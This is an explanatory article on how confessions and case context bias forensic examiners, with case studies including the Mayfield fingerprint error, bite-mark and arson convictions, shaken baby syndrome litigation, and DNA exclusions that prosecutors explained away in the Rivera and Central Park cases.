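Kukucka and Kassin (2014) asked lay people to compare a culprit's handwriting with a defendant's. Different people had written the two samples. Participants who read that the defendant had confessed and later withdrawn the confession were more likely to say that the handwriting matched. The result was similar in a second study, in which participants judged the same samples before and after reading about the case. Both studies tested only lay people, and handwriting experts might resist the influence better.

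Itiel Dror and David Charlton (2006) tested six fingerprint experts who did not know they were taking part in a study. Each received eight pairs of prints they had already judged in real cases. Half of the pairs came with a misleading detail, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The experts changed 4 of their 24 earlier decisions when they had this information, and 2 of 24 when they did not. The difference is too small to show how strong the bias is. The two changes made without the information also show that experts sometimes judge the same prints differently on a second look.

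DNA evidence can also be open to interpretation, especially when a sample contains DNA from several people. In a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia, one of the attackers named other men as part of a plea deal. Two analysts who knew about the case concluded that one of these men could have contributed to the DNA mixture. Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while 12 excluded the man and 4 found the data inconclusive. Knowing about the case may have swayed the original analysts, but the study cannot prove this because it covered only one case and did not randomly assign which analysts knew about it.

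### Errors in the exoneration files

To see whether the same thing happens in real investigations, Kassin, Daniel Bogart and Jacqueline Kerner (2012) reviewed the files of 241 American DNA exonerations. Fifty-nine involved false confessions, and 46 of those (78%) also contained at least one other kind of error.

| Other error | Share of the 59 false confession cases |
|---|---|
| Invalid or improper forensic science | 63% |
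| Mistaken eyewitness identification | 29% |
| False testimony from informants | 19% |

Such additional errors were more common in the confession cases than in cases with a mistaken eyewitness. In 30 of the 46 confession cases with several errors (65%), the confession came first, which is consistent with it having caused the others.

But the confession may not have caused the later errors, even where it came first. Detectives who pressed a suspect until he confessed may also have pressed witnesses and laboratory staff, who would then have made mistakes even if they had never heard of the confession. In some of the other 16 cases, police may have used a mistaken identification to extract the confession. The sample also leaves out suspects whom a laboratory cleared before trial despite a false confession. The figures therefore do not measure how often a false confession corrupts other evidence.

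### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An examiner there marked seven features, places where a ridge ended or split, and used a computer to search the prints of tens of millions of people for similar ones. One of the candidates was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed.

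The FBI arrested Mayfield in May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charging him. Spanish police later told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI released Mayfield after 14 days in custody and apologised.

Government inspectors then investigated how the examiners had gone wrong. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* explains that they could compare the print from the bag with those of both men. Up to ten features really were similar in the two men's prints, which is extremely unusual. Searching a huge database makes such a coincidence more likely, because the computer picks out the closest prints even if the culprit's is not there. A fingerprint specialist who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints told the inspectors that all but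 one of the 25 to 30 mistaken identifications he had seen involved a candidate from a computer search.

However, the FBI examiner's chart for the Spanish police listed 15 matching features. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, and the inspectors found little or no sign of them in the print from the bag. They concluded that the examiner had used circular reasoning. After seeing real similarities, he used Mayfield's clear print as a guide to what the blurred one must contain, then counted what he found as further evidence of a match. He also changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. His original reading had been correct for four of the five.

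The examiners also relied on tiny details, including a pair of dots that the unit chief found very persuasive. The dots appeared in one print that Mayfield had given during his military service, but not in another print of the same finger taken the same day. When such details didn't match, the examiners apparently attributed the difference to distortion.

No one had confessed, and the examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they first identified him. Hiding information about him would not have prevented the original error, because they were misled by his fingerprint itself. What they later learned about him may have made the error harder to correct. In April the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match, and the FBI examiners said they were "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. By then they knew Mayfield's religion and knew that he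 had represented a convicted terrorist. The unit chief admitted that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that this information probably contributed to their failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence did.

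It is less clear how much harm came from telling the second examiner what the first had concluded. The inspectors did not find enough evidence to blame this practice, partly because a court-appointed expert had also agreed with the FBI. But that expert knew the FBI's conclusion too, and he later described how his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he found eight similar features. The unit chief said that in about three years and thousands of identifications, he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and the person checking the work.

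Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used the case in an experiment on five fingerprint experts. They showed each expert a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, but presented it as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. Only one expert still called it a match, according to a summary from the British Psychological Society. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The experiment shows that experts can be swayed, but with five participants and such a strong hint, it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

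### Blind procedures

Asking examiners to be careful is unlikely to be enough. In an international survey of 403 forensic examiners by Kukucka and colleagues (2017), 71% thought that bias was a concern in forensic science generally, but only 26% thought it affected their own judgments. Laboratories can instead control what examiners know and when they learn it. One such method is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence first, and receives the suspect's sample and other information only later, in a planned order. A laboratory could combine it with other safeguards as follows:

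1. A case manager who will not make the comparison reads the file, talks to the detectives and decides which tests are needed. The examiner learns only what the task requires. For a fingerprint, this might include the surface it came from but not whether anyone has confessed.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and records how clear each one is.
3. The case manager then provides the suspect's print, ideally among similar prints from other people, so that the examiner does not know which one the police expect to match.
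4. The examiner compares the prints. He or she may change an earlier reading, but must leave the original visible and record the reason for the change.
5. A second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI adopted part of this approach. Its examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see any known print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The FBI laboratory had also announced plans for blind checks that would include some non-matching pairs of prints, so that the second examiner could not assume every pair was a match.

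For eyewitnesses, the equivalent is a double-blind line-up, in which the officer in charge does not know who the suspect is and so cannot give the witness a hint. This does not help if the witness has already heard who confessed, so police need to hold the line-up before telling her anything about the case, and to ask what she has learned from other people or the press. They should also record an alibi witness's account before mentioning a confession or other evidence against the suspect. If the witness later changes her account, the court can then see what she said at first and what she had learned in between. A 2025 review by Kassin and colleagues recommends shielding both witnesses and forensic examiners from confessions.

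### Evidence for blind procedures

Experiments support some parts of these procedures. Sarah Greathouse and Margaret Bull Kovera (2009) found that identifications were better evidence of guilt when the person running the line-up did not know who the suspect was. Larry Miller (1987) asked a small group of students trained in hair comparison to compare hairs that did not match. The students made errors in about 30% of comparisons when they received only the suspect's hair, and in about 4% when they also received hairs from other people. Experienced examiners may make fewer errors, so they could benefit less.

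Research also suggests that examiners should record changes to their markings. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark the features of a print before and after seeing the print they were to compare it with. In 90% of identifications, the examiner added or removed features during the comparison. In the only wrong identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison. Changes are therefore normal, but a match that depends almost entirely on late additions deserves another look. Without a record, nobody could tell such a match from one with ordinary changes. In the Mayfield case, the inspectors could do so only because the computer search had preserved the examiner's first seven markings.

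There is much less evidence for the full procedure. These studies measured single decisions, mostly under artificial conditions, and do not show how many wrongful convictions a laboratory would prevent by adopting all five steps. Blind working also cannot make an unreliable method reliable.

### Do experts need to know about the case?

Many examiners object that they cannot work without context. A pathologist may need to know where a body lay and what medicines the person took. Someone also has to know the background to choose the right tests, and a small laboratory may have nobody to act as case manager. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the alibi research, keeping investigators blind to all context causes its own problems.

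These are good reasons to decide what information each task requires, but not to tell everyone everything. A fingerprint examiner needs to know about the surface a print was left on because it can distort the ridges, whereas a confession has no effect on them. An examiner who considers a confession might be right more often, since many confessions are true, but the examiner's opinion would then partly repeat the confession, and the court could no longer use it as an independent check.

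Cases are difficult when the same information can both help and bias an examiner. Suppose a parent has confessed to shaking a baby who died. The confession may help the pathologist decide which injuries to look for, but it may also make an ambiguous injury look like the result of shaking. The pathologist could first record the injuries and their possible causes, then read the confession, and then explain any change of opinion. The court would then know how much of the medical opinion was based on the body and how much on the confession.

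## Relying on forensic experts

Keeping an examiner from learning about a confession removes one source of error, but the examiner's method may still not work, and jurors can seldom tell. They cannot interpret a bruise or a burnt floor themselves, and an expert who explains every mark gives them a complete and consistent account. But an experienced examiner can usually explain every mark whether or not the account is true. If two tooth marks fit the suspect and a third does not, the examiner can suggest that the skin stretched. The fact-finder therefore also needs to know how often people using the method are right when tested on cases where the testers already know the answer.

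### Foundational validity

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), turned this into two requirements. The first is foundational validity, which a method has if studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate (its measured error rate is low enough for the intended use). The second is validity as applied, which means that the examiner in the case can use the method reliably, did so, and claimed no more than the studies support.

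If a method leaves little to judgment, such as analyzing DNA from a single person, researchers can check it step by step. If it depends on judgment, PCAST recommends treating the examiner as a "black box", which means giving many examiners samples whose source is known and counting the wrong answers.

The strength of a forensic match as evidence depends on examiners' error rates. Suppose examiners declare a match in 90% of comparisons when two samples share a source, and in 2% when they do not. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which would raise a 20% probability that the suspect is the source to 92%. If examiners instead declared a match in 20% of comparisons between samples from different sources, their testimony might sound the same, but the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability only 53%.

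Even DNA testing has an error rate. Two people are extremely unlikely to share a full profile, but laboratories sometimes mix up or contaminate samples. If such mistakes produced a false match once in a thousand tests, the likelihood ratio for a reported match could not exceed about 1,000, however rare the profile.

A study's design also affects the error rates it measures. In some firearms studies, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among those supplied, so an examiner could choose the closest match. PCAST (2017) reports that such studies underestimated the rates of false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100.

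### Two reports and their critics

DNA testing first exposed the weakness of some older methods by clearing people whom other forensic experts had helped to convict. Congress then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study the field. Its 2009 report traced the problems to the whole system rather than a few bad analysts. Training was uneven, laboratories lacked common standards, and courts admitted much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation". PCAST followed up by assessing seven methods that compare samples.

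| Method | PCAST's conclusion as of January 2017 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid |
| Fingerprints | Valid |
| DNA from a complex mixture | Valid only for some computer methods and a limited range of samples |
| Matching ammunition to a particular gun | Not yet established, with only one well-designed study |
| Bite marks | No supporting studies |
| Matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe | No supporting studies |
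| Microscopic hair comparison | No supporting studies |

Prosecutors objected. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) pointed out that Eric Lander, who led the working group, was on the board of the Innocence Project, and that the group included no forensic scientists. It also argued that American rules admit "technical" and "specialized" knowledge, which doesn't have to meet a scientific test. Kaminar, in a Texas prosecutors' journal, lists further objections from the FBI, the federal firearms agency and crime laboratory directors, including complaints that PCAST had overlooked relevant studies. In 2021 the Justice Department rejected PCAST's criteria, arguing that there is no single way to validate a method and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

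The Justice Department is right that an error rate from one study is only a rough guide to a particular examiner's work on a particular sample. But that is a reason to test more examiners on more kinds of sample, and it does not justify relying on a method that nobody has tested. PCAST had invited its critics to send any studies it had missed. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, and none established the accuracy of bite-mark analysis. The Justice Department, which had complained of missing studies, replied that it had none to add. Lander's connection to the Innocence Project matters less because any critic could have answered PCAST by producing a good study.

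### Microscopic hair comparison

A hair examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect side by side under a microscope, looking at features such as colour and pigment. Hairs vary on one person's head and can look alike on different people, so similarity alone cannot identify anyone.

FBI examiners often implied that hair comparison could identify a specific person. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began to review testimony in more than 3,000 cases. The first results, released in 2015, covered 268 trials in which examiners had given hair evidence against the defendant. In 257 of them, the examiner had made scientifically invalid statements. Some claimed that a hair came from one person and no other, some gave a probability without supporting data, and some cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers as a reason to trust them.

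That review measured exaggeration in court, so it does not show how often the hairs came from someone else. A 2002 FBI study comes closer. Max Houck and Bruce Budowle used DNA to recheck 80 hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable from the known sample, and 9 of them (11%) came from a different person. This is the share of matches that were wrong, whereas the false positive rate is the share of hairs from different people that examiners wrongly match. Nine errors among 90 such hairs would be a false positive rate of 10%, but nine among 20 would be 45%. The share of wrong matches also depends on how good police are at choosing suspects, so a court cannot apply the 11% to a case in which there was little other reason to suspect the defendant.

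A committee of hair specialists told PCAST that the error rate was unknown but that this did not make their discipline "any less scientific". They cited a century of research on how hair varies between people and populations. Such research can suggest which features to compare, but it cannot show how often an examiner mistakes one person's hair for another's. The FBI has routinely combined microscopic comparison with DNA testing since 2000. Examiners can still use the microscope to choose which hairs to test, and DNA can correct a false match before trial.

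### Bite marks

A forensic dentist who compares a suspect's teeth with a mark on skin must first decide that the mark is a bite. The dentist then assumes that front teeth differ enough to tell people apart and that skin records the differences accurately. Dentists have testified on this basis that a particular person made a mark.

In the few studies that PCAST found, false positive rates were typically above 10% and sometimes much higher, even though several studies made the task easier by always including the right answer. Examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST thought the method had little prospect of becoming valid, so it advised against spending much money on it. A 2023 research review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found no adequate support for the claims that the front teeth leave a unique pattern, that skin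 preserves it, or that examiners can interpret it accurately.

The National District Attorneys Association replied that forensic dentists have extensive training and that the best of them compare several people's teeth without knowing who the suspect is. It argued that bite marks are especially useful in child abuse cases, where only a few people had access to the child and a dentist can often exclude all but one. This reasoning has the same weakness as the firearms studies. It works only if the mark is a bite and one of those few people made it.

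In December 1993 Jimmie Duncan was looking after his girlfriend's daughter, 23-month-old Haley Oliveaux, in West Monroe, Louisiana. He told police he had left her in the bath while he washed the dishes, then found her face down in the water. The police first booked him for negligent homicide. Prosecutors raised the charge to first-degree murder after the pathologist Steven Hayne and the dentist Michael West said they had found bite marks and signs of sexual assault. In 1998 a jury convicted Duncan and sentenced him to death.

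*He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) reports that West did not testify because a professional board had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks. The jurors never saw a video of his examination, in which he pressed a mould of Duncan's teeth into the girl's body and dragged it across her skin. West has described this as a "direct comparison" technique, but it seems to have created the marks. He has since said he no longer considers bite-mark analysis reliable enough for court.

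Judge Alvin Sharp overturned Duncan's conviction in 2025. Duncan left prison on bail that November after 27 years on death row, according to the Innocence Project's *Jimmie 'Chris' Duncan Is Released After 27 Years on Louisiana’s Death Row*. On 29 June 2026 the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Sharp's decision, ProPublica reported. The district attorney, Steve Tew, had told the court that he did not need the bite marks, because nobody else had been alone with the child. That fact would identify Duncan as the killer only if the girl was murdered, and the bite marks and supposed sexual assault were the reason for thinking she was. A defence expert believes she drowned by accident. The girl's mother told a bail hearing that the prosecutor's office had lied to her and that Duncan should go free, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

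Duncan could still face another trial. *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (Webster and Flynn, August 2026) reports that Tew has until June 2027 to decide and still believes that Duncan deserves execution.

Sheila Denton waited even longer for a final decision. A Georgia court convicted her in 2006 of murdering Eugene Garner, largely because of bite-mark testimony. In 2020 a judge ruled that this testimony would not meet current standards and granted her a new trial. Without it, the case rested on one witness, whose credibility the defence had damaged at trial. Denton left prison that April after 15 years, but prosecutors did not drop the charges until September 2026, according to the Innocence Project's *After 21 Years, Sheila Denton Is Exonerated in 2004 Murder*. The organisation counts at least 40 wrongful convictions and indictments involving bite marks.

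### Signs of arson

Fire investigators used to learn from older colleagues a set of signs that supposedly revealed arson. They took puddle-shaped burns on a floor as evidence that someone had poured a flammable liquid, and a web of fine cracks in window glass as evidence that the fire had been unusually hot and fast. They rarely found out whether their reading of a real fire was correct.

In December 1991 a fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three young daughters. Two investigators found some twenty of what they took to be signs of arson, and concluded that he had poured liquid through the children's bedroom and the hallway and set it alight. Their theory explained the burn marks, the cracked glass and the speed of the fire. But the signs all depended on the same untested beliefs about how fires behave, so the theory was less well supported than their number made it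 seem. A laboratory found traces of a flammable liquid only by the front door, and a possible source was the barbecue the family had kept on the porch.

Experiments undermined the main signs of arson. In 1991 fire experts in Jacksonville, Florida, tested a similar accusation against another father by burning a furnished house without pouring liquid on the floor. A room reached flashover, the point at which heat ignites everything exposed in it, in less than five minutes, and the fire left the kind of floor patterns that investigators had attributed to poured liquid. Prosecutors dropped the case. Laboratory tests also showed that glass cracks in this way when it cools suddenly, for example when firefighters spray it with water.

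In a 2005 exercise, instructors burned two rooms past flashover and asked 53 fire investigators to name the quarter of each room in which the fire had started. Three were right about the first room and three about the second. Guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers for each room. The instructors did not ask about arson, but an investigator who gets a fire's origin wrong can easily misjudge its cause.

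Shortly before Willingham's execution, the scientist Gerald Hurst told Texas officials in a report that nothing in the evidence showed arson. The state executed him anyway in February 2004. In 2009 Craig Beyler, whom the Texas Forensic Science Commission had hired to review the case, also found no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. A prisoner had testified that Willingham confessed to him, but he later withdrew the claim. None of this establishes how the fire started, and Texas has never officially cleared Willingham. The leading American guide for fire investigators, first published in 1992, rejects the old signs of arson.

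### Shaken baby syndrome

Doctors who suspect that someone has shaken an infant look for three symptoms, known as the triad: bleeding between the brain and the skull, bleeding at the back of the eyes, and impaired brain function. Some doctors have testified that only shaking could explain these symptoms. Because the symptoms supposedly begin soon after the shaking, prosecutors can use a single medical opinion to argue both that a crime occurred and that the person who was with the child committed it.

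The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025) traces the theory of shaken baby syndrome to a 1968 study of whiplash in car accidents, in which the neurosurgeon Ayub Ommaya found that rotation of the head could injure the brain without a direct blow. In 1971 Norman Guthkelch used this study to suggest that shaking might cause bleeding around an infant's brain. John Caffey then publicised the danger, but conceded that the evidence was "manifestly incomplete and largely circumstantial". In 1987 Ann-Christine Duhaime tested the idea with infant models and concluded that shaking alone did not produce the syndrome. Ommaya later criticised how other doctors had used his study, and Guthkelch also came to question the science.

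The American Academy of Pediatrics adopted the broader term "abusive head trauma" in 2009 because impacts and other forces can also cause such injuries, but it still considers shaking a valid diagnosis. In a 2018 consensus statement, which the academy endorsed, doctors wrote that there was "no controversy" about the medical validity of abusive head trauma. They acknowledged Duhaime's finding and responded by citing confessions from caregivers who said they had shaken a child. Duhaime's models are not conclusive either, because an infant's brain and blood vessels may respond differently.

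The confessions are valuable evidence only if they are independent of the diagnosis. A parent may have confessed because an investigator insisted that the medical findings left no other explanation. Studies of the triad also need independent evidence. Researchers cannot experiment on infants, so they have to sort past cases into abuse and accident. If doctors in those cases relied on the triad to diagnose abuse, the triad will appear to predict abuse very well. A better study would use cases with separate evidence, such as a video or a reliable witness, but there are few of these.

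Some forensic examiners told PCAST that doctors also rely on experience where studies are lacking. PCAST replied that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, and are allowed to follow a hunch, but expert witnesses are not. Similarly, a doctor who thinks abuse is fairly likely has good reason to alert child protection services, even if the evidence falls far short of what a conviction requires.

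In *Nieves*, prosecutors had charged two fathers after one doctor concluded in each case that shaking was the only explanation. On 20 November 2025, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled six to one that juries should not hear this testimony. The legal test was whether the relevant scientific communities generally accepted the theory. The majority agreed that many doctors accepted it. But because the theory had begun with biomechanics, the study of forces on the body, the majority also required the state to show that biomechanical engineers generally accepted it, which the state had not done.

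Justice Rachel Wainer Apter, dissenting, objected that the majority had let individual engineers veto the view of every major medical society. She noted that every other state admits such testimony, and would have let the jury weigh the competing experts. Much of the disagreement was about which experts' acceptance counts, but acceptance by either group doesn't establish an error rate, since a whole profession can agree on a method that nobody has tested. The decision covers only shaking without impact. Prosecutors in New Jersey can still use other evidence of abuse, and if new research supports the diagnosis, they can offer it again under a newer test that assesses reliability more directly.

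### Robert Roberson

In 2003 a Texas jury convicted Robert Roberson of murdering his two-year-old daughter Nikki and sentenced him to death. Nikki had been ill and had visited a hospital days before she died, and Roberson's lawyers say she had undiagnosed pneumonia. Prosecutors replied that the science had not changed as much as the defence claimed. They also relied on witnesses who had said Roberson had a bad temper and would shake and spank Nikki when she cried. Texas's highest criminal court refused to overturn the conviction in January 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

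In 2024, however, the same court overturned a similar conviction because research had cast doubt on the syndrome. Andrew Roark had received 35 years for injuring his girlfriend's child (Texas Public Radio, *Dallas man's shaken baby syndrome conviction overturned by Texas' highest criminal court*, 2024). In October 2025, a week before Roberson's scheduled execution, the court stopped it and told the trial court to reconsider his case in light of Roark's. Judge Gina Parker dissented, arguing that Roberson's was not a shaken baby case because the injuries described at trial showed that someone had beaten the child to death (The Texas Tribune, 2025). If she is right, doubts about the syndrome matter much less, so the trial court will need to examine those injuries as well as the triad.

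In June 2026 Roberson's lawyers filed their arguments on the Roark decision, while the state missed the deadline and asked for more time, according to KTBB's *New development for death row inmate*. On 4 December his lawyers told the court about another Texas shaken baby case, against Chandler Horak, which ended in September after the prosecutor spoke to a forensic expert and the medical examiner. Roberson remains on death row, and his lawyers are still asking for an evidentiary hearing date, according to KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing*.

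### Returning to court when the science changes

Prisoners in such cases often have no new facts about the crime, only a new scientific understanding of the same burns or bruises. Texas passed a law for this situation in 2013, and California followed in 2014. In Texas, a prisoner has to show that the scientific evidence was not available at the trial, that a court would now admit it, and that the jury would probably not have convicted if it had heard the evidence. The court that stopped Roberson's execution relied on the Texas law, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

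A Louisiana law allows prisoners to prove factual innocence. Duncan's was the first case in which the state's supreme court applied it, according to *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* (Reutter, 2026). Proving innocence is harder than showing that a jury would probably have acquitted, especially if nobody can now establish how a child died.

Under either kind of law, prosecutors can argue that the remaining evidence is enough. Judges then have to ask how much of that evidence depended on the discredited science. Suppose the probability of abuse is 5% before any evidence of guilt, and testimony about a father's temper is three times as likely if he abused the child as if he didn't. The testimony and a diagnosis with a likelihood ratio of 100 together raise the probability to 94%. Without the diagnosis, the testimony raises it only to about 14%.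 Jurors who had heard the diagnosis might have given the testimony much more weight than it has on its own.

Courts also have to be willing to use these laws. After Roberson repeatedly failed to win relief under Texas's 2013 law, some state legislators believed that the courts were not applying it properly. In 2025 the Texas House overwhelmingly passed a bill to strengthen the law, but the bill died in the Senate.

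## Re-examining guilt when DNA contradicts the conviction

Roberson and Duncan asked courts to reassess old evidence. A DNA test can instead add a new fact, sometimes decades after the trial, by showing that semen or blood from the crime did not come from the convicted person. Prosecutors, judges or members of a body that reopens cases then have to decide whether that person could still be guilty. The result clears the person if the culprit must have left the sample, but means much less if somebody else could have.

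The prosecution may drop the case, or it may change its account of the crime so that the person remains guilty. The usual changes are these:

- An unknown accomplice left the sample.
- The victim had consensual sex with someone else before the crime.
- The sample was contaminated or too degraded to trust.
- The defendant took part in a different way, for example by helping the man who left the sample.

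People explained away mismatched evidence long before DNA testing. In 1894 French army officers suspected Captain Alfred Dreyfus of writing an unsigned letter that offered military secrets to Germany. Alphonse Bertillon, who ran the Paris police's identification service, compared the letter with Dreyfus's handwriting. He took the similarities as signs of guilt and explained the differences by saying that Dreyfus had forged his own handwriting so that he could later claim someone had framed him. On this theory no sample of writing could have cleared Dreyfus. A court martial convicted him, although another officer, Ferdinand Esterhazy, had written the letter. France's highest court annulled the verdict in 1899, but a second court martial also convicted Dreyfus, and the high court did not clear him until 1906.

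### Convictions despite an exclusion

In Garrett's group of 66, courts convicted 19 false confessors despite a DNA exclusion. Eleven of them came from the 26 newer cases, which date from a time when DNA testing was more familiar. According to Garrett, the other eight were exonerated only after further tests had also pointed to someone else. These figures do not show how often courts disregard an exclusion, because the group leaves out anyone whom prosecutors released or juries acquitted after the first test.

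Two Illinois cases show how the revised accounts worked. In the Englewood case in Chicago, four teenagers confessed to raping and strangling a woman together, but each put the attackers in a different order. DNA from her body excluded all four. Prosecutors argued that a group had committed the crime and suggested that the sample had degraded, although the laboratory had identified male DNA in it. There was no evidence besides the confessions, and at one of the trials the judge said that the 22-page confession was enough for him. In 2010 new tests pointed to Johnny Douglas, a convicted murderer. He had been at the scene when police found the body and had told them he did not know the victim.

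The Dixmoor case involved five youths and a murdered 14-year-old girl. The sample contained DNA from one male, who was not one of the five. The prosecutor implied that the girl had had consensual sex up to 72 hours before her death, but never identified a partner and told jurors, "We will never know" whose DNA it was. The prosecutor also told them that DNA was great evidence "when it applies". But if a match would have made guilt much more likely, the lack of one must make it less likely, by an amount that depends on how often a guilty person would leave no detectable DNA. In 2011 the DNA matched a paroled rapist, twenty years older than the youths, who had no known connection with the girl.

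In Michigan, Jamie Lee Peterson changed his confession after police learned that DNA excluded him. He now said he had committed the murder with another man. His lawyer told the jury that nobody had mentioned a second attacker until then.

### Juan Rivera's three trials

In August 1992 someone raped 11-year-old Holly Staker and stabbed her 27 times while she was babysitting in Waukegan, Illinois. Police questioned Juan Rivera, a teenager with an IQ of 79, over four days that October. According to the Illinois Appellate Court's *People v. Rivera* (2011), his first signed confession described the girl changing into a nightgown. Officers questioned him again about details they believed were wrong, and one admitted he might have asked, "She had a multi-colored shirt on, right?" The second confession described her clothes correctly.

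The prosecution relied most on a blue mop that someone had used to damage the back door. Rivera mentioned the mop to the two sergeants questioning him, who said they had not known about it. But Sullivan, Mascherin and colleagues pointed out for the defence, in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant Juan A. Rivera, Jr*, that the police team had known about the mop since three days after the crime. The team discussed its evidence at daily meetings, and several other members had questioned Rivera. Rivera was wearing an electronic ankle monitor at the time of the murder because of a burglary charge, and its records indicated that he was at home.

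A jury convicted Rivera in 1993, and another convicted him in 1998 after an appeal court ordered a retrial. In 2005 a laboratory tested sperm from a swab taken at the autopsy and found that it was not his. Both sides accepted this result. A judge granted a third trial, at which the prosecution offered two explanations for how Rivera could still be guilty.

| Version | What it had to assume | Evidence against it |
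|---|---|---|
| Original: Rivera raped and killed the girl alone, and the sperm is the killer's | The confession was true and the monitor was wrong | The sperm is another man's |
| Contamination: Rivera did it, and the sperm came from another case | The autopsy swab picked up no sperm from the attack, and stray sperm reached it within about a day | A laboratory saw sperm on the swab the day after the autopsy, and later tests found only one man's DNA |
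| Earlier sex: Rivera did it, and another man had had sex with the girl beforehand | The girl had such a partner, his sperm stayed in her body, and Rivera left no trace | An expert said the sperm was recent, and there was no semen on the underwear she had worn since that morning |

The only support for the idea that the girl was sexually active came from her twin sister, who described childhood incidents, including one in which a friend's brother molested the twins when they were eight. No witness said the girl was having sex with anyone at the time of her death.

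Sullivan and colleagues stressed that the two new theories were mutually exclusive. That alone is not a reason to reject them, since a prosecutor can argue that one or the other must be right. The chance that either is right is the sum of their probabilities, but if both are very small, the sum is still very small. Jurors may feel that the prosecution has answered the DNA evidence twice, even though both answers are poor.

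After four days the third jury convicted Rivera of murder in the course of a sexual assault. It acquitted him on the only count that did not depend on a sexual assault, and convicted him on the charges that the sperm most directly contradicted. The jurors had not heard some important evidence, because the judge had barred the defence from showing how widely newspapers had reported the facts in the confessions, and from calling Saul Kassin to explain how police questioning affects vulnerable suspects.

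In December 2011 the Illinois Appellate Court reversed the conviction outright. It rejected the defence's claim that DNA trumps all other evidence, because a person can be guilty without leaving any DNA. But it held that no reasonable jury could have believed the prosecution's explanations beyond a reasonable doubt, and that those explanations distorted the scientific testimony "to an absurd degree". Three prisoners had claimed that Rivera incriminated himself in jail. One of them had tried to sell case papers to a newspaper, and another came forward only after being thrown out of the Rivera family's home.

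Later evidence made the earlier-sex theory even harder to believe. In 2014 the unknown man's DNA profile was found on a weapon from the fatal beating of Delwin Foxworth, who was attacked in the same county in 2000, while Rivera was in prison. According to CBS News, another man, Marvin Williford, was serving 80 years for that killing, and his lawyer asked for a new trial because of the match. If Rivera were guilty, the girl's supposed partner would also have had to leave DNA, by coincidence, on a weapon from a second killing. According to Crime Immemorial's *Holly Staker* (2026), nobody has been arrested based on the profile.

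### The Central Park case

In the Central Park case, prosecutors eventually gave up the theory that the five teenagers were guilty, but some police officers did not. The theory had begun with the boys' statements. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, Kevin Richardson, for instance, said that his group had chased the jogger and knocked her down, that several boys had pulled off her clothes and that Antron McCray had sex with her. Democracy Now! (2002) reported that the confessions were sometimes wrong about when, where and how the attack happened.

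| Version | Account | What it had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Police, April 1989 | The five attacked and raped the jogger | The confessions were true despite their errors |
| Trials, 1990 | The five did so with at least one more attacker, who escaped | The missing man left the semen, and the five left none |
| Police review, 2003 | The five attacked her, and Matias Reyes raped her towards the end or afterwards | Reyes lied about acting alone or did not know about the first attack, and the boys confessed falsely to a rape but truthfully to an assault |

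The accomplice theory became testable in 2002, when Reyes, a serial rapist, confessed and his DNA matched. If he had been the missing member of the group, the boys' statements should have fitted his account, but he said he had been alone. The prosecutor Nancy Ryan told the court in *Affirmation in Response to Motion to Vacate Judgment of Conviction* that the five had contradicted one another on almost every important point, including who started the attack and who raped the woman. The district attorney consented to clearing them, and a judge vacated the convictions that December.

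A panel reviewing the case for the New York Police Department nevertheless concluded that the five had probably attacked the jogger before Reyes raped her. This account fits the DNA, and the boys had been in the park that night with a larger group, some of whom attacked other people. But the panel's evidence that the five attacked the jogger came mainly from their confessions. If they had confessed to a rape they did not commit, the panel needed an independent reason to believe what they said about the assault. According to The New York Review of Books, some police officers and prosecutors went further and insisted that Reyes's confession was false. Kassin et al. observe that people who confess falsely carry a stigma even after exoneration.

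### Jurors and the prosecutor's theory

Jurors who convict despite a DNA exclusion may not simply trust confessions more than DNA. In *When Self-Report Trumps Science* (2016), Sara Appleby and Saul Kassin had mock jurors read about a defendant who had confessed but whom DNA excluded. Most did not convict when the prosecutor left the contradiction unexplained, but they became more willing to convict when the prosecutor offered a theory that reconciled the confession with the test.

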